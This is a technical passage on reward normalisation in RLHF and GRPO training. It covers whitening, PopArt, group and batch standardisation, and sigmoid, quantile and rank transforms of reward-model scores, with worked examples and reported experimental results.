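Whether this affects length also depends on how the program treats the padding after a short summary. The printed function has no mask, a list of ones and zeros marking the positions of real tokens. If the padding also receives the constant and counts towards the total, every summary collects it the same number of times and length makes no difference. If the program removes the padding after whitening, only real tokens are penalised, which favours shorter summaries. The printed function does not show which happened during training, so this explanation is an interpretation of the code that nobody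 appears to have tested. A run that only divided the rewards by s would test it directly.

*The embarrassing redundancy of reward whitening and reward normalization in PPO*, a blog post, quotes a version of the function from TRL that does use a mask. The post argues that reward whitening is unnecessary because it only multiplies the return from each token onwards by a factor and shifts it by a constant. The critic can learn the same change, and advantage whitening then removes the factor. This argument is sound for the factor. The constant, however, depends on how many tokens are left, as the post notes in a footnote, and the argument assumes that the critic can predict that number.

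But even a perfect critic does not remove the incentive to write less, because it can predict only the average number of remaining tokens. Suppose a summary is equally likely to stop at once or continue for ten tokens, and each token carries a penalty of 0.05. The critic predicts a penalty of 0.25. Stopping incurs no penalty, so its advantage is +0.25. Continuing incurs a penalty of 0.5, so its advantage is −0.25.

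Other code mishandles padding, which can favour longer answers. The trainer in *Phase-Conditioned Reward Shaping for Token-Efficient LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares several answers position by position. It includes padding in the mean and standard deviation and applies the mask only afterwards. Suppose two of four answers have ended by position 40, the padding counts as 0, and the other two answers each have a reward of 1 there. The mean is 0.5, so both longer answers get an advantage of about +0.87. If the padding were excluded, both advantages would be 0 because the two remaining rewards are equal.

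### Keeping the critic on the same scale

Changes in the running mean and variance also make the critic's task harder. In the two-batch example, an answer with a raw score of 3.2 had a standardised score of 1.60 before clipping, and later 0.16. A critic that had learned to predict the first value would then be wrong, even though the answer and the reward model had not changed.

van Hasselt and colleagues designed a method called PopArt for this kind of problem. It leaves the rewards alone and normalises only the values that the critic learns to predict. The critic's last layer produces a normalised prediction w · h + b, and the program converts it to raw units by multiplying by s and adding m. Whenever the statistics change, the program also corrects the last layer:

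w_new = (s/s_new) w and b_new = (s b + m − m_new)/s_new.

These formulas keep every raw prediction unchanged. Suppose the critic's normalised output is 0.5 when m is 2.0 and s is 0.75, so its raw prediction is 2.375. If m then rises to 3.0 and s to 1.25, the same output would mean 3.625, even though the critic's weights have not changed. PopArt scales the weights to 60% and adjusts the bias, which changes the output to −0.5 and keeps the raw prediction at 2.375.

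Van Hasselt and colleagues developed the method to avoid clipping rewards. An earlier Atari-playing system clipped every reward to the range from −1 to 1, so eating a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man, worth up to 1,600 points, counted the same as any small gain. The system therefore learned to collect frequent rewards instead of large ones. With the new method, they could remove the clipping without lowering overall performance.

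In RLHF, PopArt would have the advantage of leaving the KL coefficient in raw units, because the score and penalty are combined into the reward before any normalisation. A limit on changes to the critic's normalised output would also adapt to the spread of the returns. PopArt's last-layer correction does not transfer exactly to a recipe like PPO-max, which normalises the score but not the KL penalty. When the scale s changes in PPO-max, the score part of the return changes but the KL part does not, so no single correction works for both parts.

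The order of the updates matters less than the theory might suggest. The original method updates the statistics before training on a new target, which guarantees a limit on the size of the normalised target. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) trained on each batch before updating the statistics, with α = 0.0003, and found no need to do the reverse. It also kept s between 0.0001 and 1,000,000 to avoid numerical problems. These experiments used games, where rewards vary far more in size than reward-model scores usually do.

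Normalisation can also limit how engineers use the critic after training. *Don't throw away your value model!* (2023) uses the critic to guide a search for better answers during text generation. If PPO whitened the rewards, the critic's predictions carry a scaling factor that the raw rewards lack, so the search cannot simply add the two and has to rely on the critic's predictions alone.

### Defaults in PPO libraries

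Current PPO code in TRL does not use running statistics. In the July 2026 documentation, Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* is in the library's experimental module. It has a KL coefficient of 0.05 and reward whitening switched off, and it lists no option for a running mean or deviation. An older configuration file, Hugging Face's *ppo config*, had options for scaling, standardising and clipping scores, all off by default.

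The example run in the current documentation leaves reward whitening off and uses the 1-billion-parameter supervised and reward models from Huang and colleagues. GPT-4o mini preferred the trained policy's summaries 64.7% of the time, compared with 33.0% for the supervised model. PPO can therefore work well on this task without running statistics. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) notes that TRL's PPO does whiten advantages, which is a separate step, and describes this as important.

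Other libraries make different choices. Yin and colleagues cite OpenRLHF as their example of standardising with fixed constants. verl, which adapted its advantage calculation from TRL's, passes a mask of the answer's tokens to that calculation. verl also offers either a fixed KL coefficient or an adaptive controller with a target KL.

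## Normalising within the group of answers to one prompt

GRPO needs neither a calibration set nor running statistics, because it standardises each answer's reward within its own group. For a group of G answers to one prompt, the advantage of answer i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m) / s,

where m is the mean of the group's rewards and s = √( Σ (rⱼ − m)² / G ) is their standard deviation. If all the rewards are equal, the formula gives 0/0. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, define the advantages as 0 in that case, and code gets the same result by adding a tiny constant to s.

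### What each step removes

Subtracting the group mean m from each score rᵢ removes the prompt offset c(x) exactly, because the offset shifts both by the same amount. Engineers therefore don't have to estimate offsets, and changing the mix of prompts doesn't move the zero point.

The group's mean includes the answer's own reward, which slightly shrinks the difference between the two. The best explanation of the blue sky scores 3.2, which is 1.2 above the group's mean of 2.0 but 1.6 above the mean of the other three. For a group of G answers, the first difference is always (G − 1)/G times the second, or 3/4 here. RLOO avoids this factor by using the mean reward of the other answers as the baseline.

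Dividing by s removes the size of the differences between scores, which the labellers' comparisons did determine.

| Scores | Mean | Deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2, 1.6, 2.0, 3.2 | 2.0 | 0.75 | −1.07, −0.53, 0, 1.60 |
| 1, 3, 5, 7 | 4.0 | 2.24 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| 5.00, 5.01, 5.02, 5.03 | 5.015 | 0.011 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that a labeller prefers the best answer to the worst is 99.8% in the second group and 50.7% in the third, yet the policy receives the same advantages for both groups.

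Dividing by the standard deviation also limits the advantage an outstanding answer can receive. Raising the highest score increases both its distance from the mean and the standard deviation, so no advantage in a group of G answers can exceed √(G − 1), which is 1.73 for a group of four. The best answer reaches this limit whether the scores are 1, 1, 1 and 2 or 1, 1, 1 and 101.

### Near-ties magnify the reward model's errors

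A reward model rarely gives two different answers exactly the same score, so in nearly every group some answers score above the mean and others below it, even if all are equally good. Suppose the model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 among answers to one prompt. If the standard deviation of true quality is 2, quality accounts for 94% of the variance in the scores. If it is only 0.1, quality accounts for 4%. Dividing by the group's standard deviation makes the advantages equally large in both groups, so the policy learns as fast from the errors as from the real differences. Without the division, the second group's advantages would be a quarter the size of the first group's.

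Even rounding can change the advantages. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format in which many models run, the next number above 5 is about 5.03. The scores 5.00, 5.01, 5.02 and 5.03 would round to 5.00, 5.00, 5.03 and 5.03, giving advantages of −1, −1, 1 and 1.

Wang, Li and colleagues call this effect an "illusory advantage" in *Pref-GRPO* (2025). They trained an image generator, FLUX.1-dev, on groups of eight images that all started from the same random noise. Reward models often give such similar images nearly identical scores, and the size of the policy gradient is proportional to 1/s, where s is the standard deviation of the group's scores. During training the scores kept rising while the images got worse. Training with the reward model UnifiedReward led to unnaturally dark images, and training with HPSv2 led to oversaturated ones.

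Their alternative has a judge model compare every pair of images in the group and uses each image's share of wins as its reward. On a 600-prompt benchmark graded by Gemini 2.5 Pro, the original generator scored 61.30. Training against HPSv2 lowered the score to 58.77, while training against UnifiedReward raised it to 63.62 and training on win rates raised it to 69.46.

These results fit the explanation but do not isolate the effect of dividing by the standard deviation. A different model, UnifiedReward-Think, compared the pairs and may simply have judged better. The method also still divides the win rates by their standard deviation, so a consistent ranking of eight nearly identical images produces the same advantages as a consistent ranking of eight very different ones.

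*Plan-R1* (Tang, Kan and colleagues, 2025) provides a cleaner test. It trained a driving planner with a rule-based reward that is zero if the car collides or leaves the road, and otherwise depends on factors such as comfort, speed and progress. After pre-training, nearly 80% of the groups contained no safety violation, so their rewards differed only in those other factors. Suppose four safe plans in one group earn 0.90, 0.92, 0.94 and 0.96, while in another group three plans earn 0.90 and the fourth crashes and earns 0. After subtracting each group's mean, the crash gets −0.675 and the worst plan in the safe group gets −0.03, a ratio of more than 22. After dividing by each group's standard deviation, they get −1.73 and −1.34, a ratio of about 1.3.

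Tang and colleagues replaced each group's standard deviation with one constant for all groups. Ordinary GRPO had lowered the planner's collision-avoidance score from 94.83 to 93.87, but the version with the constant raised it to 97.32. The route-progress score was lower with the constant (91.94) than with ordinary GRPO (94.11). Learned rewards could cause the same problem if a policy's answers to most prompts differ only in style and a few contain dangerous advice.

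### The policy that GRPO trains towards

GRPO usually adds the KL penalty to the loss after computing the advantages, so dividing by the group's standard deviation s rescales the reward but not the penalty. In units of the raw reward, the effective KL coefficient is βs, which varies from prompt to prompt. At β = 0.04, it is 0.09 for the scores 1, 3, 5 and 7 but only 0.0004 for the four scores near 5. The penalty is weakest where the answers' scores differ least. As with running statistics, it weakens further if training makes the rewards more alike.

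Vojnovic and Yun work out where this leads by looking for stationary policies, at which further training would change nothing. They leave out the limit on step size. For large groups, a stationary policy satisfies

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) / ( 1 − (r(x, y) − m)/(βs) ),

where m and s are now the mean and deviation of the reward under π itself. The usual KL-regularised optimum multiplies the reference probability by e^(r/β) instead. The two formulas nearly agree for answers close to the average but not for poor ones. With β = 0.5 and s = 1, an answer two deviations below the mean keeps 20% of its reference probability under GRPO. The exponential formula would leave it with 1.8%, relative to an average answer.

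The denominator must stay positive, so no answer with nonzero probability under the policy can score more than β standard deviations above the mean. With β at 0.04, TRL's default when Vojnovic and Yun wrote their paper, the policy can meet this condition only by giving nearly all its probability to the best-scoring answers.

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, equally likely under the reference policy, with scores of 5.00 and 5.01. At β = 0.04, the usual optimum gives the second answer a probability of 56%. GRPO's stationary policy gives it 99.96%, whatever the size of the gap in its favour. Even if the reference policy almost never gave the better answer, the stationary policy would give it with a probability of at least 1/(1 + β²), or 99.8%.

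With groups of two, the advantages are +1 and −1 unless the rewards are equal, so only the sign of the difference remains. GRPO then maximises the chance that an answer scores higher than another from the same policy. In the two-answer example, this gives the better answer a probability of 98%. Larger groups keep the relative spacing of the scores but not their scale.

The division is only one of two reasons why the exponential disappears. The other is the way GRPO estimates the KL penalty. For each sampled answer it computes

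u − log u − 1, where u = π_ref(y | x)/π(y | x).

The average of this quantity over the policy's own answers equals the KL from the policy to the reference. Its gradient, however, treats the sampled answers as fixed, so it omits the effect of policy changes on which answers are sampled. This makes it the gradient of the KL in the opposite direction, from the reference to the policy. That divergence mainly penalises giving low probability to answers that the reference policy would give, which is why poor answers keep so much probability. Multiplying each term by the ratio of the answer's new probability to its probability at sampling corrects the gradient.

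With this correction and no division, the optimum returns to

π_ref(y | x) e^((1 − 1/G) r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

The factor 1 − 1/G comes from including each answer in its own baseline. It has the same effect as raising β by a third for groups of four and by 7% for groups of 16. Correcting the KL term alone is not enough, because the reward in the exponent is then standardised under the same policy that training is meant to find. Vojnovic and Yun give an example in which two different policies satisfy the resulting equation.

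### Right-or-wrong rewards and the arcsine objective

If a correct answer earns a reward of 1, a wrong one earns 0, and the policy answers correctly with probability p, then in a large group the mean reward is p and the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). A correct answer gets an advantage of √((1 − p)/p), and a wrong one gets −√(p/(1 − p)). At p = 0.5 these are 1 and −1. At p = 0.05 they are 4.36 and −0.23, so a rare correct answer counts for much more than any single wrong one.

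*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that GRPO's average update maximises the average of 2 arcsin √p over the prompts, where p is the share of correct answers to a prompt. Without the division by the standard deviation, the average update follows the gradient of p, so training maximises the share of correct answers. The division multiplies this gradient by 1/√(p(1 − p)), the derivative of 2 arcsin √p. This factor is 2 at p = 0.5 and 4.6 at p = 0.05. Raising p from 0.05 to 0.10 therefore adds 0.19 to the objective, while raising it from 0.50 to 0.55 adds 0.10. The function is symmetrical around p = 0.5, so raising p from 0.90 to 0.95 also adds 0.19.

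The weights are less extreme in real groups than in the large-group limit. If the probability of a correct answer to a prompt is p = 0.05, 66% of groups of eight contain no correct answer and contribute nothing. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) replaces the limit with an exact identity, in which the group's standard deviation sets the size of the update. Averaging that deviation over all possible groups and dividing by p(1 − p) gives the weight on the gradient of p.

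| Chance of a correct answer | Large groups | Groups of 16 | Groups of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 0.05 | 4.6 | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| 0.01 | 10.1 | 3.7 | 2.6 |

As p approaches 0 or 1, the weight approaches √(G − 1) instead of growing without limit. With groups of eight, a prompt at p = 0.05 has a weight only a third higher than one at p = 0.5, rather than more than double. *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) derives that without the division, the weight is (G − 1)/G for every prompt.

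The curved objective also explains why GRPO code should not put the KL penalty into the reward the way PPO does. If all the answers in a group are correct, their rewards differ only in the penalties, and the division magnifies those differences to a standard deviation of 1, however small β is. Yao and colleagues show more generally that adding the penalty before normalising changes the arcsine objective, and they report that such runs collapsed. They instead compute the advantages from the correctness reward alone, then subtract from each token's advantage β times the sum of the log-ratios for that token and all later ones. This penalises early tokens for the divergence they cause later, which GRPO's usual penalty does not.

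### The dispute over the division

In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) call the weighting a difficulty bias, because very easy and very hard questions get more weight than they would if training maximised the share of correct answers. They also object that GRPO divides each answer's loss by its length. A long wrong answer then receives a smaller penalty per token than a short one, which encourages rambling. Their version, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), removes both the division by length and the division by the group's standard deviation.

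Contested prompts still get more total weight than almost decided ones in GRPO, although dividing by the group's standard deviation narrows the gap. In a group with seven correct answers and one wrong one, the wrong answer gets an advantage of −2.65 and each correct one gets 0.38, so the absolute advantages add up to 5.3. In a group split four to four, every advantage is 1 or −1 and the total is 8. The division reduces the ratio between the two totals from 2.3 to 1.5. *What Broke & Why* says that GRPO puts the most emphasis on almost decided prompts and very little on contested ones, which is true of individual answers but not of whole groups.

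Liu, Cao and colleagues, whose *Restoring the Sweet Spot* derived the KL of 1/(2β²) for standardised rewards, argue for dividing by the standard deviation. With raw 0/1 rewards, the leading term of the KL is p(1 − p)/(2β²), where p is the policy's success rate on the prompt, so the optimal policy can move only about a fifth as far on a prompt with p = 0.05 as on one with p = 0.5. Dividing by the standard deviation, √(p(1 − p)), allows the same movement on every prompt that the policy sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong.

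Whether every prompt should change the policy by the same amount depends on why the rewards for some prompts have a small standard deviation. If the reward reliably marks answers right or wrong, a small deviation means that success or failure is rare, and a rare success on a hard problem is worth learning from. With a learned reward, a small deviation more often means that the answers are about equally good. Giving each prompt equal influence then lets the reward model's errors change the policy as much as real differences in quality do.

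Experiments have not settled whether to divide by the standard deviation. Liu, Chen and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition mathematics and tested it on five benchmarks. Dr. GRPO kept answers from growing longer after the reward had levelled off and made wrong answers much shorter, while maintaining accuracy. But the researchers removed the divisions by standard deviation and by answer length at the same time, so the shorter answers are little evidence about the effect of the standard deviation, and the length term is the more obvious cause.

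*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) changed the terms one at a time in a model of about 1 billion parameters, training for 80 steps on grade-school mathematics. Ordinary GRPO reached an accuracy of 0.526. Dr. GRPO reached 0.529 and 0.544 with two random seeds, and was the only variant to beat the ordinary run with both. But the gains were no larger than the difference between seeds, and all the variants were still improving when training stopped.

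Liu, Cao and colleagues removed only the division by the standard deviation. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps with eight answers per question, and measured the percentage of correct answers over 16 attempts at each test question.

| | Chemistry | Physics | Biology | Materials | Tool use | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With division | 68.5 | 64.7 | 58.9 | 69.8 | 67.3 | 65.8 |
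| Without division | 63.9 | 69.1 | 53.2 | 73.3 | 63.5 | 64.6 |
| Test questions | 210 | 80 | 50 | 94 | 68 | |

The division helped on three tasks and hurt on two. With so few test questions, differences of four or five points could easily be chance. The researchers see the higher average as support for their theory, but the theory concerns how far a KL penalty lets the policy move. They set the KL coefficient to zero, so this experiment cannot test it.

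### Dividing by the deviation of the whole batch

One version of *REINFORCE++* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) subtracts each group's mean and then divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch. Because the group means have been subtracted, prompt offsets cannot inflate this deviation, so it measures the typical spread within prompts. Dividing by the same number for every prompt preserves the difference between near-ties and clear wins. Like any statistic recomputed during training, the deviation can drift as the policy changes.

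The standard deviation can also be estimated much more steadily from a batch than from a single group. If scores are Gaussian, the standard deviation of four answers to the same prompt varies by about 42% from one group to the next. Across a batch of 256 groups of four with the same underlying spread, the estimate varies by less than 3%.

Hu and colleagues also prove that GRPO's advantage is a biased estimate, because an unusual reward changes the standard deviation by which it is divided. The theorem compares the standardised advantage with the raw difference in reward, which would rarely be equal anyway because they are in different units. The proof is useful mainly because it shows that the divisor depends on the answer's own reward, which is also why no advantage can exceed √(G − 1).

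In the main test with group means, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to use Python on mathematics problems. Batch normalisation averaged 24.10 over five sets of competition problems, compared with 22.58 for GRPO and 21.85 for PPO. About 70% of the gain over GRPO came from one set, AIME 2025, and GRPO did slightly better on AIME 2024. The batch-normalised method also used a different estimate of the KL penalty.

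The contrast was sharper when the models were trained on only 30 problems. The model trained with GRPO solved 95.0% of them but almost none of the new problems in AIME 2025, even with 16 attempts at each. The batch-normalised version solved 71.0% of the training problems and 40.0% of the new ones within 16 attempts. It solved only 2.5% of the new ones with a single attempt, so neither model was reliable on new problems. Hu and colleagues also cite ScaleRL, a study using 16,000 GPU-hours, which found batch normalisation "slightly superior" to group normalisation.

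Only one of these comparisons, by Hu and colleagues, used a learned reward. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model against a Bradley-Terry reward model fitted to about 700,000 preference pairs. GRPO with four answers per prompt scored 46.8 on a chat benchmark, and batch normalisation with one answer per prompt scored 46.7. GRPO's KL rose much faster, as one would expect if near-ties weaken its penalty, but the two methods also differed in group size and in where they applied the penalty. RLOO, which used groups of four and did not divide by the standard deviation, scored 44.6. So this comparison does not show that removing the division improves the final policy.

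### Choosing β after removing the division

Removing the division also changes the effective KL coefficient from βs to β, so keeping the same balance between reward and KL penalty on a prompt requires multiplying β by s.

For rewards between 0 and 1, the standard deviation s is at most 0.5. A number between 0 and 1 is never smaller than its own square, so rewards with mean p have a variance of at most p(1 − p), which is at most 1/4. When the division by s is removed, β should therefore be at most half its old value. For a right-or-wrong reward, an old value of 0.04 becomes 0.02 at p = 0.5 and 0.009 at p = 0.05. Leaving β at 0.04 would make the penalty twice as strong in the first case and 4.6 times as strong in the second. A run without the division may then learn less simply because its penalty is stricter.

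Reward-model scores have no such bound. If their typical deviation within a prompt is 2, β should rise from 0.04 to 0.08. No single β can reproduce the old penalty on every prompt, but multiplying by the typical deviation is a sensible starting point. A fair comparison would then tune β separately for each version or compare the policies at the same measured KL.

Runs without a KL penalty have no β to adjust, but removing the division still changes how much each prompt counts relative to the others.

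Common libraries let users switch between the methods with one setting. Liu, Cao and colleagues, who trained with verl, turned advantage normalisation on or off with an option. Versions of TRL from late 2025 could divide by the group's standard deviation, by the batch's, or not at all. Dividing by the group's standard deviation is also useful if a reward has several parts with different units. For example, *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) standardises each of several learned preference dimensions within the group before adding them up.

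## Sigmoid, log-sigmoid and rank transformations of the score

Apart from clipping, every method so far subtracts one number from the scores for a prompt and divides by another. Sigmoid, log-sigmoid and rank transformations are nonlinear, so the same gap between two scores can become a larger or smaller gap in reward depending on where the scores lie. Adjusting β cannot compensate for this. The highest-scoring answer to a prompt still gets the highest reward, but its margin over the next one changes.

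### Why a curve needs a reference score

After a nonlinear transformation of the score, the prompt offset c(x) no longer cancels. For example, the two explanations of the blue sky score 3.2 and 1.2, which the log-sigmoid maps to −0.04 and −0.26. At β = 1, the optimal policy therefore multiplies the odds of the first explanation against the second by 1.25. Another reward model that fits the comparisons equally well might score them −1.8 and −3.8. The log-sigmoid maps these scores to −1.95 and −3.82, and the factor becomes 6.5. With raw scores, the factor is 7.4 for both models.

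Subtracting the score of a reference answer to the same prompt, as in *ChatGLM-RLHF*, removes the offset before the sigmoid or log-sigmoid is applied.

### Deriving the log-sigmoid reward

In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang and colleagues start from a goal: the policy should sample the answers that the reference policy might give, restricted to good ones. They call an answer good if a labeller would prefer it to a chosen reference answer. By Bayes' rule, the distribution of good answers is proportional to π_ref(y | x) P(good | x, y). An exponent controls how strongly goodness counts:

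target(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) P(good | x, y)^(1/β).

The optimum for any reward u is proportional to π_ref(y | x) e^(u(x, y)/β), so the two match if u is the logarithm of P(good | x, y). Under the Bradley-Terry model that probability is the sigmoid of a score difference, which gives

u(x, y) = log σ( r(x, y) − r_ref(x) ),

where r_ref(x) is the reference answer's score. At β = 1, one could sample from the target by hand: draw an answer from the reference policy, ask a labeller to compare it with the reference answer, and keep it only if it wins. At β = 0.5, it would have to win with two independent labellers.

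The log-sigmoid reward rises one for one with the raw score far below the reference score and flattens out just under zero far above it. Its slope is 0.98 at four units below the reference, 0.5 at the reference and 0.02 at four units above. Training therefore gains little from improving answers that are already good, and more from improving poor ones.

Wang and colleagues compare two answers that beat the reference 99% and 99.9% of the time. Their raw scores differ by 2.3, so at β = 1 the optimal policy for raw scores multiplies the second answer's odds relative to the first by about 10. With the transformed reward, the factor is 0.999/0.99, or about 1.01. The transformation can therefore change which answer the policy favours. If the reference policy gives the first answer five times as often as the second, training on raw scores makes the second twice as likely as the first, while training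 on transformed scores leaves the first about five times as likely. A reward model probably cannot distinguish a 99% answer from a 99.9% one, so the factor of 10 would mostly amplify noise.

### Experiments with the log-sigmoid reward

A reference score that is too low makes the reward saturate before the answers are good, while one that is too high puts every answer on the straight part of the curve, where the transformation has almost no effect. For helpfulness, Wang and colleagues sampled 64 answers per prompt from the starting policy and used the 85th percentile of their scores. They estimated this percentile with two small predictors, for the mean and standard deviation of a prompt's scores, assuming a Gaussian distribution. For harmlessness, they used variations of "I can't answer that" as the reference answer.

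"Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models" tested the log-sigmoid transformation by training a small PaLM 2 model with PPO on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, using reward models with 220 million parameters. Repeating each run with many values of β made it possible to compare policies at the same KL from the starting policy. The transformed reward did better than the raw reward at every KL, according to both a larger reward model and a prompted PaLM 2 model. The larger reward model counted a helpful answer as a win only if it beat the 85th percentile of the starting policy's answers, the same threshold used in the transformation. The PaLM 2 result is better evidence because that judge compared each answer with a random one from the starting policy.

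At matched KL, training on the transformed reward produced fewer answers with very low or very high scores. It also made the model less likely to format helpful answers as lists or tell people to consult a therapist, doctor or lawyer, both of which the raw reward had encouraged.

An ablation on the helpfulness task tested the two steps separately. Subtracting the reference score alone made no difference, as expected for a prompt offset. Applying the log-sigmoid alone made the policy worse than training on raw scores. This in effect uses a reference score of 0 for every prompt, which may be far too low for one prompt and far too high for another.

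### The chance of winning as the reward

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, drop the logarithm. They sample M answers from the reference policy and reward the policy with

(1/M) Σ σ( r(x, y) − r(x, y_m) ),

which is the reward model's estimate of the chance that a labeller would prefer the new answer to one of the reference policy's. The reward always lies between 0 and 1. Unlike the log-sigmoid, it also flattens out at the bottom: with one reference answer, the slope at four units below it is 0.02 instead of 0.98, so the policy learns little from the difference between two very bad answers.

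Fu and colleagues want a bounded reward mainly because large rewards make the critic's predictions unstable. They prove an upper bound on the variance of the return, but at their discount factor of 0.999 this bound is a million. It is less useful than the simpler fact that a single reward between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 1/4.

Their main experiment trained Gemma2-2B with PPO on about 33,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, with ten reference answers per prompt and a KL coefficient of 0.005. The table gives length-controlled win rates, in per cent, against the supervised model on AlpacaEval 2.0, as judged by DeepSeek-V3. The researchers chose the "best" checkpoint on a separate test set, so the final checkpoint can score slightly higher in the table.

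| Reward | After one epoch | Best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1 | 70.5 |
| Standardised with running statistics | 0.0 | 69.9 |
| Clipped at one running deviation | 0.0 | 70.6 |
| Rescaled by running minimum and maximum | 67.0 | 69.0 |
| Log-sigmoid, 85th percentile | 47.6 | 72.2 |
| Sigmoid, average over reference answers | 70.8 | 69.4 |

Three further baselines changed the reward model instead of its scores. Averaging the weights of five reward models reached 60.7% after one epoch. Separating length from quality and penalising large scores both ended at zero.

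A policy trained on raw scores collapsed so badly that, when asked for slides about chip design in aerospace, it wrote about "enchanting architectural mosaics". But every method had produced a good policy earlier in training, and the best checkpoints hardly differ. The practical benefit of the sigmoid is that it prevented the later collapse, so engineers need not stop training at exactly the right moment.

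Curvature cannot explain the whole effect, because rescaling by the running minimum and maximum is linear and worked nearly as well. A likely reason is that both methods shrink the reward relative to the KL penalty, which raises the effective KL coefficient. If the scores span ten units, dividing by their range raises the coefficient from 0.005 to 0.05. The sigmoid's slope is at most 1/4, so it raises the coefficient to at least 0.02, and to about 0.28 for an answer four units above a single reference. Fu and colleagues found that raising the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 with raw scores lowered the reward-model score but improved the win rate. The table does not compare methods at equal KL, so a stricter penalty on raw scores might have produced much of the same improvement.

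The comparison between sigmoid and log-sigmoid is also hard to interpret. The log-sigmoid version used a higher reference score and had no lower bound on its reward, and either difference could have made it less stable. Both papers support the need for a reference score. Fu and colleagues tried several S-shaped curves and got higher win rates when they subtracted a reference score, for which one reference answer per prompt was enough.

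On Anthropic's helpfulness data, PPO with raw scores collapsed on Gemma2-9B and Llama3.1-8B, while applying a sigmoid to the scores kept training stable on both. Qwen3-4B-Base did not collapse with either reward, and the sigmoid brought no clear benefit. Two of the researchers judged 200 answers from the smallest model's sigmoid run and preferred the trained policy's answers 70.0% and 71.5% of the time, close to the automated judge's 68.5%.

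The sigmoid made less difference with GRPO, which Fu and colleagues attribute to the absence of a critic. Group normalisation also undoes much of the saturation. If four answers have sigmoid rewards between 0.990 and 0.999, dividing by their standard deviation spreads them out as if they differed widely.

### Quantiles of the reference policy's scores

The sigmoid still depends on the unit of the score. Multiplying all the scores by a large number turns the curve into a step, so each comparison with a reference answer becomes a win or a loss. The average over many reference answers is then a quantile, the share of the reference policy's answers that score no higher than the answer being scored. Any increasing transformation of a prompt's scores, including a change of offset or unit, leaves this quantile unchanged.

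*InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2024) defines a quantile reward as the share of the reference policy's answers to a prompt that a given answer outscores, with ties counted as half a win. The average of this reward over a policy's answers is the policy's win rate against the reference policy, as judged by the reward model, so training on it maximises that win rate directly. The paper also shows that transforming the quantile further can suit the policy to how it will be used, for example when users will sample several answers and keep the best. Such transformations improved win rates under these conditions by up to 3% to 8%.

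Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, use quantiles to solve a different problem. Their method, QRPO, trains on stored answers by fitting β log(π/π_ref) to its value at the optimum, which is the reward minus β log Z(x). Estimating Z(x) from samples is hopeless for many rewards: with standard Gaussian scores and β = 0.1, they calculate that it would take about 10⁴⁰ samples. But the quantiles of the reference policy's own answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the reward model, if ties are rare. Z is therefore the same for every prompt:

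Z = β ( e^(1/β) − 1 ).

A given β then also has the same effect for every prompt and reward model. For small β, the KL at the optimum is about log(1/β) − 1, which is 1.3 nats at β = 0.1 and 3.6 nats at β = 0.01. With standardised Gaussian scores, it would be 50 and 5,000 nats. If the reward is instead the logarithm of the quantile, the optimal policy weights the reference policy's answers by their quantile to the power 1/β. This gives the same distribution as drawing 1/β + 1 answers from the reference policy and keeping the best, or the best of 11 at β = 0.1.

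The reward cannot exceed 1, so an answer that beats every sampled reference answer gets the same reward whether it wins slightly or by five units. This protects against reward-model errors if the model is unreliable for such answers, but it discards useful information if the difference is real.

Matrenok and colleagues compared QRPO with REBEL, which fits raw score differences between pairs of answers. QRPO had a higher length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 for both models and both datasets they tried, by 3.7 to 10.3 percentage points. QRPO also learns from single answers rather than pairs, so quantiles may not explain the whole gain. For one dataset, QRPO used a single reference score per prompt, so each quantile was either 0 or 1. One reference score was enough because a stronger model had written the training answers. When the starting model wrote the answers, more reference scores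 steadily improved the result.

### Ranks within a group

Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, rank the answers within a group instead of comparing them with the reference policy's. The best of G answers gets an advantage of 2, the worst gets −2, and the rest are evenly spaced:

A = 2 − 4 (rank − 1)/(G − 1).

The four explanations of the blue sky get advantages of 2, 0.67, −0.67 and −2. Choi and colleagues argue that reward models learn which answer is better more reliably than how much better it is, so the update should use only the order. Using only the order also prevents an outlier from squeezing the other advantages together.

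The method discards the spacing between scores, which GRPO keeps. Suppose three good answers score 3.02, 3.01 and 3.00 and a bad one scores −2. GRPO gives the good ones nearly equal advantages of about 0.58 and the bad one −1.73. Ranking gives the four answers 2, 0.67, −0.67 and −2, so training discourages a good answer because it scored 0.01 less than another. Like GRPO, ranking also exaggerates near-ties, since four almost identical scores still receive the full range of advantages. Because each answer is ranked only against the policy's other answers, the reward never saturates as the policy improves.

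Choi and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on summarisation and chat, with eight answers per prompt. With GPT-5 as the judge, the rank-trained policy won 46% to 62% of comparisons against a policy trained with GRPO for the same number of steps. The win rate varied with the checkpoint and sampling temperature but was usually above 50%. The rank-trained policy also matched GRPO's best validation score in about half the steps. Part of that speed may come from larger updates, because with eight answers the root mean square of the rank advantages is about 31% larger than that of GRPO's. Larger advantages also make the KL penalty relatively weaker, and the KL did rise faster. A comparison at equal KL would show how much the ranking itself contributes.

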